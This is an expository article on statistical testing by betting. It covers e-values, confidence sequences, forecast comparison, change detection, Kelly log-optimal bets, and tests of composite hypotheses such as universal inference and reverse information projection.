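One study used e-values and confidence sequences to compare the website FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by betting odds for all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds did better, with an e-value of 2,979 against the hypothesis that they were no better on average. A 95% confidence sequence put their average advantage between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score, where lower scores are better. This is strong evidence of a tiny difference. A short series of games can easily mislead. In the seven games of the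 2019 World Series, a forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 on average, better than both the odds (0.295) and FiveThirtyEight (0.302).

Choe and Ramdas also tested a defensive forecaster, which uses past errors to avoid losing to Skeptic. It trailed the odds by 0.009 to 0.014, while a constant forecast of 50% trailed them by 0.007 to 0.011. Defending against a calibration test evidently did little to help it predict baseball.

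### The same forecasts under both hypotheses

Both studies examined rain forecasts for the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich between 2007 and 2017, using half the data to fit three forecasting methods and half to compare them. The first method was a parametric model designed for rainfall, and the second was a reduced version of it that ignored how much the ensemble's runs disagreed. The third was more flexible and assumed only that a higher ensemble forecast never lowers the chance of rain.

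The table shows results for next-day forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel's e-values test whether the reduced model is never worse. Their p-values come from the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of the average difference. The last column shows whether Choe and Ramdas found the other method better on average, using an e-process and a threshold of 20.

| Compared with the reduced model | Airport | E-value against "never worse" | P-value for the average | Better on average? |
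|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible method | Brussels | 5 billion | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Flexible method | Frankfurt | 160 billion | 0.02 | No |
| Flexible method | London | 15 | 0.13 | No |
| Flexible method | Zurich | 30,000 | 0.006 | No |
| Full model | Brussels | 130 | 0.07 | No |
| Full model | Frankfurt | 2,400 | 0.000003 | Yes |
| Full model | London | 2.8 | 0.37 | No |
| Full model | Zurich | 62 | 0.0003 | Yes |

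The comparison between the full and reduced models at Brussels shows how the hypotheses differ. The full model's average penalty was 0.117 and the reduced model's was 0.118, and neither test of the average found a clear advantage. But the e-value of 130 shows that the reduced model was worse at least some of the time.

The Frankfurt results are harder to interpret. An e-value of 160 billion is overwhelming evidence that the flexible method was sometimes better, but the e-process gave too little evidence that it was better on average. I would not conclude that the average difference was zero, since the Diebold–Mariano test detected a difference.

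The Diebold–Mariano test relies on assumptions about how the score differences behave over time. The e-process doesn't need those assumptions, so its lower power probably explains part of the gap.

Henzi and Ziegel also show how to restrict a comparison to the occasions that matter, provided Skeptic can identify them before the outcome. They used only days when the full or the reduced model gave at least a 50% chance of very heavy rain, and tested whether the reduced model was at least as good under every proper scoring rule. For next-day forecasts, the e-value was 3,703 at Brussels, from 116 such days, and below 1 at the other three airports. The average of the four is above 900, which is strong evidence against the claim that the reduced model was as good at all four airports, but it doesn't support preferring the full model in Frankfurt, London or Zurich.

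### Why successful forecasters must agree

Suppose Skeptic can't say which of two forecasters is better, but sees that they keep disagreeing. She can still be sure of beating at least one of them. She starts with one unit against each and, in both cases, bets on the average of their two forecasts. If A says 30% and B says 50%, she bets on 40%:

| Outcome | Capital against A multiplied by | Capital against B multiplied by | Product of the two |
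|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.333 | 0.8 | 1.067 |
| Dry | 0.857 | 1.2 | 1.029 |

Each day one of her bets loses, but the product of her two capitals grows by at least 2.9% whatever the weather. After 327 days of such forecasts, the product is at least 10,000, so at least one of the capitals has reached 100.

The same thing happens with any two different forecasts. If A gives the outcome probability p and B gives it q, the product grows by the factor

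((p + q)/2)²/(pq) = 1 + (p − q)²/(4pq),

which is above 1 unless p = q. If the forecasts differ by at least some fixed amount, however small, on infinitely many days, the product grows without limit, and so does Skeptic's capital against at least one forecaster. If both forecasters withstand her bets, their forecasts must therefore converge.

Two successful prediction strategies produce similar predictions, in the general wording of *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction*. Philip Dawid called this "Jeffreys's law" in 1984. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) proves several versions of the law by constructing explicit betting strategies for Skeptic, with guarantees that hold after a finite number of rounds. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) considers forecasters who announce a distribution for the entire future at every step.

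Success here has to mean more than calibration. In the earlier example, where the chance of rain alternated between 90% and 10%, the forecaster who always said 50% and the rival who knew the pattern were both calibrated but never came to agree. The law also doesn't imply that forecasters who agree are well informed, since this Skeptic has nothing to bet on if both always say 50%.

Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, ask whether the law holds when predictions are evaluated with a loss function instead of by betting. They prove its strongest form for logarithmic loss and for bounded squared error, but only its weakest form for absolute error. Absolute error may be harder because of how it behaves under averaging. The average of two different forecasts has a smaller squared error than the average of their squared errors. For yes-or-no outcomes, however,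 its absolute error equals the average of their absolute errors, so averaging forecasts that disagree doesn't by itself reduce the loss.

### Detecting when forecasts go wrong

A forecaster may do well for years and then deteriorate, perhaps because a sensor fails or the climate shifts. Skeptic's capital is slow to reveal the change, because she loses money while the forecasts are good. Suppose the forecaster always gives a 30% chance of rain, which is correct for the first 100 days, and Skeptic bets on 50% throughout. Her capital typically falls from 1 to about 0.0003. If the true chance of rain then rises to 50%, she needs about 94 days to get back to 1.

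She can avoid this by adding a new unit of money before every round. If Lₙ is the factor by which her bet multiplies money in round n, her total is

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

If two wet days are followed by a dry one, for example, she has 1.67 after the first day, 4.44 after the second and 3.89 after the third. Her total is the same as the combined money of many gamblers, with a new one starting each day with one unit. Whenever the forecasts go wrong, one of these gamblers has just started and has no earlier losses to recover.

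Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, call such a process an e-detector. By definition, as long as the forecasts remain valid, its expected value when she stops is at most the expected number of rounds played. The bound holds here because she has put in one unit per round and none of her bets is favourable. If she raises the alarm when the total first reaches 1,000, her expected total at that moment is at least 1,000, so the expected number of rounds before a false alarm is also at least 1,000.

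This guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a bettor with a single unit ever raises a false alarm. With new money arriving every day, a false alarm will usually come eventually, and it may come early, because the guarantee covers only the average time to a false alarm. In return, the delay in detecting a real change doesn't depend on how long the forecasts were good beforehand. With a threshold of 1,000, Shin and colleagues' bound implies an average delay of at most about 104 days in the rain example.

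Skeptic can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 in 1,000 by giving the successive gamblers smaller and smaller stakes that add up to no more than one unit. But the later the change comes, the longer she typically takes to notice it.

For likelihood-ratio bets, the rule for Mₙ is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a classical method of detecting change. Shin and colleagues extend it to any valid bets, including bets against hypotheses that contain many distributions. The bets can come from the calibration tests above or from conformal test martingales, which test whether the order of the data matters. Another classical method, CUSUM, uses only the most successful gambler's capital instead of the total across all gamblers. At the same threshold, it never raises the alarm sooner than Shiryaev–Roberts. Skeptic can safely lower the CUSUM threshold only if she knows enough about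 how the data behave before the change.

In their worked example, Shin and colleagues monitored a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, from the 2010–11 season to 2017–18. They started from the hypothesis that the team would lose by an average of at least one point per game, and bet on a change to winning by an average of more than one. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000, which means more than ten regular seasons between false alarms on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned to the team. Shin and colleagues chose the starting hypothesis after seeing the team's poor results in 2010–11, so the example is more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

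A threshold that suits one series may be too low for many. If a weather service monitored all 198 German forecast series with a threshold of 1,000 and restarted each detector after an alarm, the guarantee would allow a false alarm about every five days on average. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms across the whole service, it would need a threshold of 198,000 for each series. In the rain example, the higher threshold raises the bound on the average detection delay from 104 days to about 165.

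## Choosing bets when the alternative is uncertain

Any nonnegative payoff at a fair price is a valid bet, so a bettor needs a further goal to choose among valid bets. The usual goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of her capital under the alternative. This is the Kelly criterion, and bets that meet it are called log-optimal.

### Why the logarithm

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the probability under the null hypothesis is 0.5, so bets pay even money. A bettor who stakes everything on heads each time maximises her expected capital, which grows by 20% a toss. If she starts with 1 euro, her expected capital after ten tosses is 6.19 euros. But she has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing and only a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 euros.

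Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler in this position, who hears results early over an unreliable private wire. If he bets everything each time, he eventually goes broke with probability one. Kelly had him stake a fixed fraction f of his capital instead. W wins and L losses then multiply it by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L, and the logarithm of this product is a sum, W ln(1 + f) + L ln(1 − f). By the law of large numbers, the average of this sum per bet tends to

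0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This growth rate is highest at f = 0.2, where it is 0.0201.

The argument doesn't depend on how the gambler values money. Kelly imagines that the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The winnings then add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return.

Breiman showed in 1961 that the same strategy is also best in the long run for reaching a given fortune in as few bets as possible and for having as much as possible after a given number of bets. Ramdas and Wang derive the criterion from two requirements on any ranking of bets. The ranking must not change when the bettor multiplies both bets by the same earlier e-value. If repeating a bet makes her capital almost certain to pass any threshold eventually, repeating a higher-ranked bet must do so too. Only the expected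 logarithm, or a ranking equivalent to it, meets both requirements.

### The best bet against a known alternative

Betting 20% of capital on heads at even odds multiplies the capital by 1.2 after a head and by 0.8 after a tail. These factors are the likelihood ratios of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 to a fair coin. In general, betting so that capital is multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null maximizes the expected logarithm of capital under the alternative.

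To prove this, let P be the null hypothesis and Q the alternative. Every fair bet has the form R/P, where R is its implied alternative. The expected logarithm of Q/P exceeds that of R/P by

E_Q ln(Q/P) − E_Q ln(R/P) = −E_Q ln(R/Q).

Since ln x is at most x − 1,

E_Q ln(R/Q) ≤ E_Q(R/Q) − 1 ≤ 0,

because E_Q(R/Q) adds up probabilities from R and can't exceed 1. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is 0 only if R = Q. This is Gibbs's inequality. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) presents the result as the counterpart of the Neyman–Pearson lemma for e-values.

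The quantity D(Q‖P) = E_Q ln(Q/P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. A bettor who knows Q achieves this growth rate, and one who bets on R achieves D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖R). The second term is the cost of her error. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the results are:

| Probability of heads she bets on | Growth rate per toss | Factor for expected capital per toss | Capital after 60 heads in 100 tosses |
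|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0150 | 1.02 | 4.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 1.04 | 7.49 |
| 0.65 | 0.0147 | 1.06 | 4.37 |
| 0.70 | −0.0024 | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | −0.0845 | 1.12 | 0.0002 |
| 1.00 | −∞ | 1.20 | 0 |

With the right alternative, she needs about ln 20/0.0201, or 149 tosses, to reach 20. Small errors in the alternative slow her only slightly, but a bet on 0.8 shrinks the logarithm of her capital by about 0.085 a toss on average, even though the coin favours heads and her expected capital rises by 12% a toss. If she puts only a third of her capital into this bet each time, the payoffs become 1.2 and 0.8, the same as with the right alternative. Ramdas and Wang prove that if a bet's expected payoff under Q is above 1, putting some fraction of her capital into it always makes the logarithm of her capital grow on average under Q.

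The likelihood ratio also has an advantage that doesn't depend on playing many rounds. If Q is true, a rival's payoff S divided by Q/P has an expected value of at most 1, because E_Q(S × P/Q) is at most the price of S under P. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (Koning, 2024) shows that this property is equivalent to log-optimality. Over successive rounds, the ratio of the rival's capital to the log-optimal bettor's is therefore a test supermartingale under Q. By Ville's inequality, the rival has at most a 5% chance of ever being 20 times as rich as the log-optimal bettor.

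### Learning the alternative while betting

A bettor who doesn't know the bias can learn it from the tosses. Abraham Wald had already mentioned both main methods in 1947.

In the plug-in method, the bettor estimates the probability of heads from the earlier tosses and bets on that estimate. Her bets are fair because the estimate uses only earlier tosses. She shouldn't use the raw frequency, because it equals 1 if the first toss is a head, and she would then stake everything on a second head. Laplace's rule avoids this by estimating the probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses.

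In the mixture method, the bettor divides her starting capital among many alternatives and uses each portion, along with anything it wins, to bet on its own alternative. With ten equal portions, her total is always at least a tenth of what she would have had by betting everything on the best of the ten. Ramdas and colleagues emphasise that the weights are shares of money and needn't represent anyone's beliefs.

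Suppose she spreads 1 euro evenly over all probabilities of heads θ from 0 to 1. After k heads in n tosses, she has

2ⁿ × ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ.

Multiplied by C(n,k), the number of ways to arrange k heads among n tosses, the integral is the probability of k heads when θ itself is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Integration by parts shows that this probability is the same for every k. There are n + 1 possible values of k, so each has probability 1/(n + 1), and her capital is

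2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n,k)).

Two heads and a tail, for example, leave her with 8/(4 × 3), or 0.67 euros. Betting by Laplace's rule gives the same result. If the tail comes last, the estimates for heads are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the payoffs are 1, 4/3 and 1/2. The two methods agree here because Laplace's estimate is the average of θ, weighted by the money currently bet on each value. The methods can differ in other problems. The plug-in method is often easier when the mixture integral is hard to compute.

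To find the price of not knowing the bias, compare the mixture with the best single θ in hindsight, which is the observed frequency p = k/n. That bet would have produced 2ⁿpᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By Stirling's approximation for factorials, it beats the mixture by a factor of about

(n + 1)/√(2πnp(1 − p)).

The logarithm of this factor is about ½ ln n plus a constant that depends on p. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the factor is 8.2, so a bettor using the mixture has 0.91 euros instead of 7.49. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the bettor has about 22 million euros instead of 556 million. The logarithm of the factor divided by n tends to 0, so the mixture's growth rate approaches that of a bettor who knew the bias.

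The loss from mixing still matters in a study of ordinary size. If heads come up 60% of the time, the uniform mixture needs about 279 tosses to reach 20, compared with 149 for the bet on 0.6. If the bettor is sure that any bias favours heads, she can limit the mixture to probabilities above 0.5, which nearly doubles her capital and cuts the tosses needed to about 240.

### Codes and regret

Information theorists found the same loss in data compression. A code designed for a distribution Q uses about log₂(1/Q(x)) bits for data x, so the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is about the number of bits saved by using Q's code instead of P's. Kelly had already found that his gambler's highest growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. For a wire that is right 60% of the time, this rate is 0.029 bits per toss, enough to double his capital about every 34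 tosses. A universal code compresses nearly as well as the best code in a family, even when its designer doesn't know in advance which code is best. For n tosses of a coin of unknown bias, it needs about ½ log₂ n more bits than the best code.

Researchers in online learning measure how much a bettor loses by not knowing the alternative, without assuming that the data follow any distribution. Her regret is the logarithm of the money the best fixed bet in hindsight would have given her, minus the logarithm of the money she has. The uniform mixture does worst on a sequence of all heads, where the best bet yields 2ⁿ and the mixture yields 2ⁿ/(n + 1), so the regret is ln(n + 1). Thomas Cover's universal portfolio puts more money than the uniform mixture on probabilities near 0 and 1, and its regret is at most ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 on every sequence. After 100 tosses, this bound is 3.0, while the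 uniform mixture's regret on all heads is 4.6.

Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, study a bettor who divides her capital between two e-values in every round. If her regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her capital grows at the highest rate any such bettor can achieve, whichever alternative is true. For small α, and under a mild condition on the payoffs, the expected time for her capital to reach 1/α is about ln(1/α) divided by that growth rate, and no other way of dividing the capital improves on this. Online Newton Step, a popular algorithm, lacks such a regret bound and can be slower.

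Two 2026 papers extend these results. In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, the bettor also chooses which of several sources to sample next, so she has to learn both how to bet and which source offers the fastest growth. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* tests a forecaster's claims about the mean of bounded data. Its strategy keeps regret after n rounds to the order of ln n on every sequence. If the claims are correct and the data keep varying, regret is eventually only of order ln ln n. After a million rounds, that is about 2.6 instead of 13.8, ignoring constants. The lower rate is possible because correct claims leave the bettor no expected profit, so the best stake in hindsight shrinks towards 0.

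### Betting for the worst case

Instead of averaging over the alternatives, a bettor can ask for a guarantee that covers all of them. Let 𝒬 be the set of alternatives. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, define the GROW bet (growth-rate optimal in the worst case) as the bet S that achieves

max over S of min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ln S].

The REGROW bet, where "RE" stands for relative, achieves

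max over S of min over Q in 𝒬 of (E_Q[ln S] − G(Q)),

where G(Q) is the growth rate of someone who knows that Q is true. GROW maximises the lowest growth rate she might get, and REGROW minimises how far she might fall behind a bettor who knew the truth.

If 𝒬 contains every coin with a heads probability of at least 0.6, the GROW bet is a bet on 0.6. It guarantees a growth rate of at least 0.0201. If the true probability is 0.8, its growth rate is 0.101, about half the 0.193 that a bettor who knew the true probability could achieve.

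GROW fails when the alternatives come arbitrarily close to the null hypothesis. Arnold and Clerico (2026), in *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable*, give the example of testing a coin against every higher probability of heads. Some of these alternatives allow almost no growth, so the best guarantee is 0, and the GROW bet always pays 1, which makes it useless. For a single toss of a supposedly fair coin, their REGROW formula bets as if the probability of heads were 0.8. Its growth trails the informed bettor's by at most 0.223, and the shortfall is about this large both when the coin is almost fair and when it always lands heads.

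But she shouldn't repeat this bet on every toss. The table above shows that betting on 0.8 is ruinous if the true probability is 0.6, because a small shortfall on each toss adds up. She should apply REGROW to the whole series of tosses as one bet, which she can then split into successive bets. Finding that bet is the same problem as designing a universal code with the smallest worst-case excess length, and her total shortfall over n tosses grows only like ½ ln n.

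GROW suits a study with a known smallest effect that matters, where the bettor wants a guaranteed growth rate even if the effect is only that large. REGROW is better when she can't name such an effect, or when she doesn't want to give up much of the growth that a large effect would allow. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) uses GROW to test whether an effect is small enough to ignore, but removes the alternatives too close to the limit. This makes the bet nontrivial, but its guaranteed growth tends to 0 as the range of removed alternatives narrows.

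GROW can fail to give a useful bet even when there is a gap between the hypotheses. If the coin could be biased toward either heads or tails, any bet on a single toss that gains on average under one bias loses on average under the other, so the GROW bet for one toss again always pays 1. Over many tosses, the bettor can put half her money on a strategy for each direction and end with at least half of what she would have made by putting it all on the right one.

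### When the study is small and nobody will repeat it

Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) similarly notes that, for trials, log-optimality assumes a potentially infinite number of stages.

Suppose a researcher will toss the coin exactly 100 times, nobody will continue the experiment, and only an e-value of 20 or more will count. She should then maximise power, and the Neyman–Pearson test does so. It rejects the fair coin on 59 or more heads, which happens 62% of the time if the probability of heads is 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 20 or more only if there are at least 63 heads, which happens 31% of the time. (If she may stop as soon as it reaches 20, her chance rises to roughly 40%.)

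Koning treats both goals as choices of a utility function, which assigns a value to each e-value. The log-optimal bettor maximises the expected value of ln S, while the Neyman–Pearson test maximises the expected value of S capped at 1/α. He objects to presenting the logarithm as the right choice for every problem, but he also doubts that power represents what most researchers want, because it values a rejection at the 1% level no more than one at 5%.

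His family of capped power utilities covers the ground between the two. One member is the logarithm of S capped at 20. The best bet is then the likelihood ratio multiplied by a constant above 1, up to a maximum payoff of 20. The bettor gives up the rare enormous payoffs and uses the money to raise the others. With 100 tosses, the constant is 1.28, and the three bets compare as follows:

| Heads in 100 tosses | 5% test as a bet | Capped bet | Likelihood ratio |
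|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 58 | 0 | 4.26 | 3.33 |
| 60 | 20 | 9.58 | 7.49 |
| 62 | 20 | 20 | 16.9 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 432 |
| Chance of 20 or more if heads has probability 0.6 | 62% | 38% | 31% |

The capped bet never leaves her with nothing, so a later researcher can build on a disappointing result. Koning also suggests a step utility, in which a researcher assigns separate values to reaching 10, 20 and 100.

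Grünwald and colleagues still maximize the expected logarithm of the payoff, but they choose the bet for an effect the study could just detect. Suppose we have 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and want to test the null hypothesis that their mean is 0. An ordinary two-sided 5% test rejects when the average is at least 0.196 from 0. A mixture bet that spreads the money over possible means, using a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, multiplies the money by 20 only when the average is at least about 0.33 from 0. A bet split between one positive and one negative mean, chosen for this sample size, does so at about 0.27. The split bet recovers much of the lost power, but it grows more slowly than the mixture in the long run if the true effect is much larger than the means it bets on.

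In a clinical trial with a fixed maximum number of patients, a bet that can reduce the capital to 0 may even be useful, because no further patient can then change the result and the trial can stop. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) designs bets for such trials. GROW bets never reduce the capital to 0 if the alternative is true, because they are designed to let the bettor keep betting indefinitely.

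The expected logarithm can also be a very poor criterion for a single study. Ramdas and Wang construct an e-value that exceeds 148 with probability 99% under the alternative, yet has an expected logarithm of minus infinity. In very rare cases, the payoff is so close to 0 that those cases dominate the average logarithm. Someone who repeatedly reinvested everything in this bet would be ruined, but it is an excellent bet for a researcher who will run only one study.

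Maximizing power makes sense when the test leads to a single final decision, as with Shafer's factory part, but a small sample alone does not justify it. If others will multiply a small study's e-value by later ones, the argument for maximizing the expected logarithm still applies.

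## Hypotheses that contain many distributions

The best bet against a single distribution P is the likelihood ratio of the alternative to P. But most scientific hypotheses are composite, meaning that they contain many distributions. The hypothesis that a drug has no effect, for example, doesn't specify how much patients differ from one another. A bet that is favourable under even one of the distributions in a hypothesis could make a bettor rich when the hypothesis is true, so a valid bet must have an expected value of at most 1 under all of them.

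### Three bets on one toss

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, without specifying which. The alternative is 0.9, and the bettor sees one toss. If she receives h on heads and t on tails, her bet is valid when

0.2h + 0.8t ≤ 1 and 0.8h + 0.2t ≤ 1.

The likelihood ratio against an equally weighted average of the two null distributions is a Bayes factor but not an e-value. The average gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the bet pays 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 on heads and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on tails. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, the bet's expected value is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48. Someone who repeated this bet would typically multiply her money by about 1.16 a toss, and by 100 in about 31 tosses, even though the null hypothesis is true.

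Two other methods give valid bets. Universal inference divides by the highest probability that any null distribution gives to the outcome, which is 0.8 for both heads and tails, though from different coins. Reverse information projection divides by the mixture of null distributions closest to the alternative, which here is just the coin with heads probability 0.8.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.8 | Growth rate at 0.9 |
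|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, equal weights | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.48 | 0.368 |
| Universal inference | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.925 | −0.102 |
| Reverse information projection | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.037 |

The Bayes factor has a high growth rate because it breaks the rule that a bet's expected value must be at most 1 under every null distribution. Its expected values under the two coins average 1, so it would be a fair bet if someone chose between the coins by a fair draw. More generally, *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that a Bayes factor is an e-value against the averaged null distribution, and that validity under every null distribution is a strictly stronger requirement.

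### Dividing by the best fit

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, need only one inequality to prove their method valid. Let q(x) be the probability of the data x under the alternative, and let p_max(x) be the highest probability that any null distribution gives them. If p is the true null distribution, then p(x) ≤ p_max(x), so

q(x)/p_max(x) ≤ q(x)/p(x).

The right-hand side is a fair bet under p, so the left-hand side has an expected value of at most 1. The bettor doesn't need to know which p is true.

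She can also learn the alternative from the data by splitting the data into two parts, fitting any alternative she likes to one part, and betting only on the other. She may then swap the parts' roles, repeat the procedure, and average the two e-values. If the observations arrive one at a time, she can use the plug-in method for the numerator and still divide by the best null fit to the whole record.

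Wasserman and colleagues developed universal inference for problems that lacked a reliable test, such as deciding whether a population is a single normally distributed group or a mixture of several. The ordinary likelihood ratio test rejects when the ratio of the two best fits exceeds a threshold, but in mixture models the ratio has no tractable distribution from which to calculate it. Universal inference uses the threshold 1/α for every model and sample size. The bettor must find the best null fit or an upper bound on its likelihood. If her algorithm stops at a poorer fit, the denominator is too small and the guarantee can fail. A poor fit to the alternative only reduces her power.

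Universal inference can be wasteful. In the coin example, the expected logarithm of its payoff on a single toss is negative even when the alternative is true, because the probabilities it divides by add up to 1.6 instead of 1. She avoids much of this waste by applying it once to a long record instead of separately to each toss. With nine heads in ten tosses, multiplying the ten single-toss payoffs gives 0.36. Applying universal inference to all ten tosses together gives 1.44, the same as reverse information projection, because the null coin that best fits the whole record is the one with a heads probability of 0.8.

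Universal inference also loses power in well-behaved problems. For n normal measurements with known standard deviation 1, the means that the ordinary 5% test does not reject form an interval with a squared half-width of 3.84/n. With the data split in half, the squared half-width for universal inference averages about 16/n, so its interval is about twice as wide. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, find that the universal threshold can be very conservative and look for the split that loses the least power.

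A bettor who only wants a yes-or-no verdict can recover some power by randomising. The test in *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects when the e-value E exceeds U/α. Given E, the probability of rejection is αE, capped at 1, so the overall probability of a false rejection is still at most α. At the 5% level, an e-value of 10 leads to rejection half the time. However, two people with the same data can reach different verdicts.

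### Dividing by the closest mixture

Grünwald and colleagues average distributions, as a Bayes factor does, but choose the weights so that the bet is valid. They look for the mixture P* of null distributions that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P*) from the alternative Q. Finding this mixture is called reverse information projection, and the resulting bet is Q/P*.

A small calculation shows why this bet is valid. Take any null distribution P and move P* slightly towards it, replacing P* by (1 − t)P* + tP for a small t. The divergence changes by

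−E_Q ln(1 − t + tP/P*) ≈ −t(E_Q[P/P*] − 1).

Since P* is the closest mixture, the change can't be negative, so E_Q[P/P*] is at most 1. The bet's expected value under P, E_P[Q/P*], is the same sum of Q × P/P* over all outcomes, so it is also at most 1.

In the coin example, mixtures of the two null distributions can give heads any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The closest to 0.9 is 0.8, so all the weight goes on the 0.8 coin. The bet stays the same if we expand the null hypothesis to include every probability of heads up to 0.8.

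For a Bayesian, the prior on the alternative therefore determines the prior on the null hypothesis. Grünwald and colleagues concede that this may feel "un-Bayesian", but they consider it a minor drawback because the resulting Bayes factor keeps its error guarantee under every null distribution. They also show that when the alternative contains many distributions too, the GROW bet is, under regularity conditions, the likelihood ratio between the two closest mixtures, one from each hypothesis.

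### The numeraire

Reverse information projection originally required the set of null distributions to be convex, the distributions to have densities on a common scale, and the smallest divergence to be finite (*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, 2024).

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, remove all of these restrictions. For any null hypothesis and any single alternative Q, they prove that there is an e-value X*, positive whenever Q is true, such that

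E_Q[X/X*] ≤ 1 for every e-value X.

They call X* the numeraire, after a portfolio in mathematical finance that no other portfolio can be expected to outgrow. The inequality is equivalent to log-optimality and determines X* uniquely except on outcomes with probability 0 under Q. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, the numeraire is the ordinary likelihood ratio.

The numeraire is always a kind of likelihood ratio, because dividing Q by X* gives a measure P* that takes the place of the closest mixture. The probabilities in P* may add up to less than 1. For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin lands heads at most a third of the time, and the alternative is that it always lands heads. The numeraire pays 3 on heads and nothing on tails, so P* gives heads a probability of 1/3 and tails a probability of 0.

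One of their examples has two null distributions, normal with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and −1. The alternative is the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar bell shape centred on 0 but much heavier tails. Its divergence from each null distribution is infinite, so minimising the divergence can't identify the best bet. The numeraire still exists, and by symmetry it is the Cauchy density divided by the equal mixture of the two null densities. Equal weights are right here, although they were wrong for the coin. An observation of 5 gives an e-value of about 183, while universal inference gives about 91.

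This is an instance of a general result. No mixture of null distributions can give the data a higher probability than the best-fitting null distribution does, and Larsson and colleagues extend this to P*. The numeraire therefore never pays less than the universal inference bet for the same alternative. In typical composite problems it sometimes pays more, so universal inference is inadmissible, meaning that some other valid bet is at least as good for every outcome and better for some. The comparison assumes a fixed set of data and a single alternative. The numeraire can be much harder to compute.

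Larsson and colleagues handle some very large hypotheses. Suppose the null hypothesis is only that a measurement is as likely to be z as −z. This includes distributions concentrated on just two points, so the null distributions have no densities on a common scale. If the alternative has density q, the numeraire is

2q(z)/(q(z) + q(−z)).

For a normal alternative with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the bet pays 1.76 if the measurement is 1 and 0.24 if it is −1. The payoffs for a measurement and its negative always add up to 2, so the bettor is betting on the sign of the measurement, given its size.

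Enlarging the null hypothesis does not always weaken the best bet. The best bet for testing a normal distribution with mean 0 against one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1, is exp(μz − μ²/2). It is still the best bet when the null hypothesis contains every distribution for which exp(λz − λ²/2) has an expected value of at most 1 for all λ ≥ 0. These distributions have means of 0 or less, and their upper tails are no heavier than the normal's in this sense.

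### Testing a mean when the variance is unknown

The t-test is probably the most familiar test of a composite hypothesis. Its null hypothesis is that the measurements are normal with mean 0 and unknown standard deviation σ, so it contains one distribution for every positive σ.

The bettor can eliminate σ by dividing every measurement by the absolute value of the first. If the measurements are 2, 3 and −1, she keeps only 1, 1.5 and −0.5. Multiplying all the data by the same positive number leaves these ratios unchanged, so under the null hypothesis they have a single joint distribution, whatever σ is. Under the alternative, their distribution depends only on μ/σ, the mean measured in standard deviations. The bettor can therefore use an ordinary likelihood ratio based on the scaled measurements, which is a test martingale.

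If she spreads her money over the possible values of μ/σ with a normal curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1/c, the result has a closed form, which Ramdas and Wang give. With S the sum of the n measurements and V the sum of their squares, the e-value is

√(c²/(n + c²)) × ((n + c²)V/((n + c²)V − S²))^(n/2).

With c = 1, the formula gives 7.8 for ten measurements with an average of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1. The ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01. After one measurement the formula always gives 1, because dividing a number by its absolute value leaves only its sign.

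In a preliminary experiment, Grünwald and colleagues found that a t-test designed for worst-case growth needed about as much data as the ordinary t-test, because the bettor could stop early.

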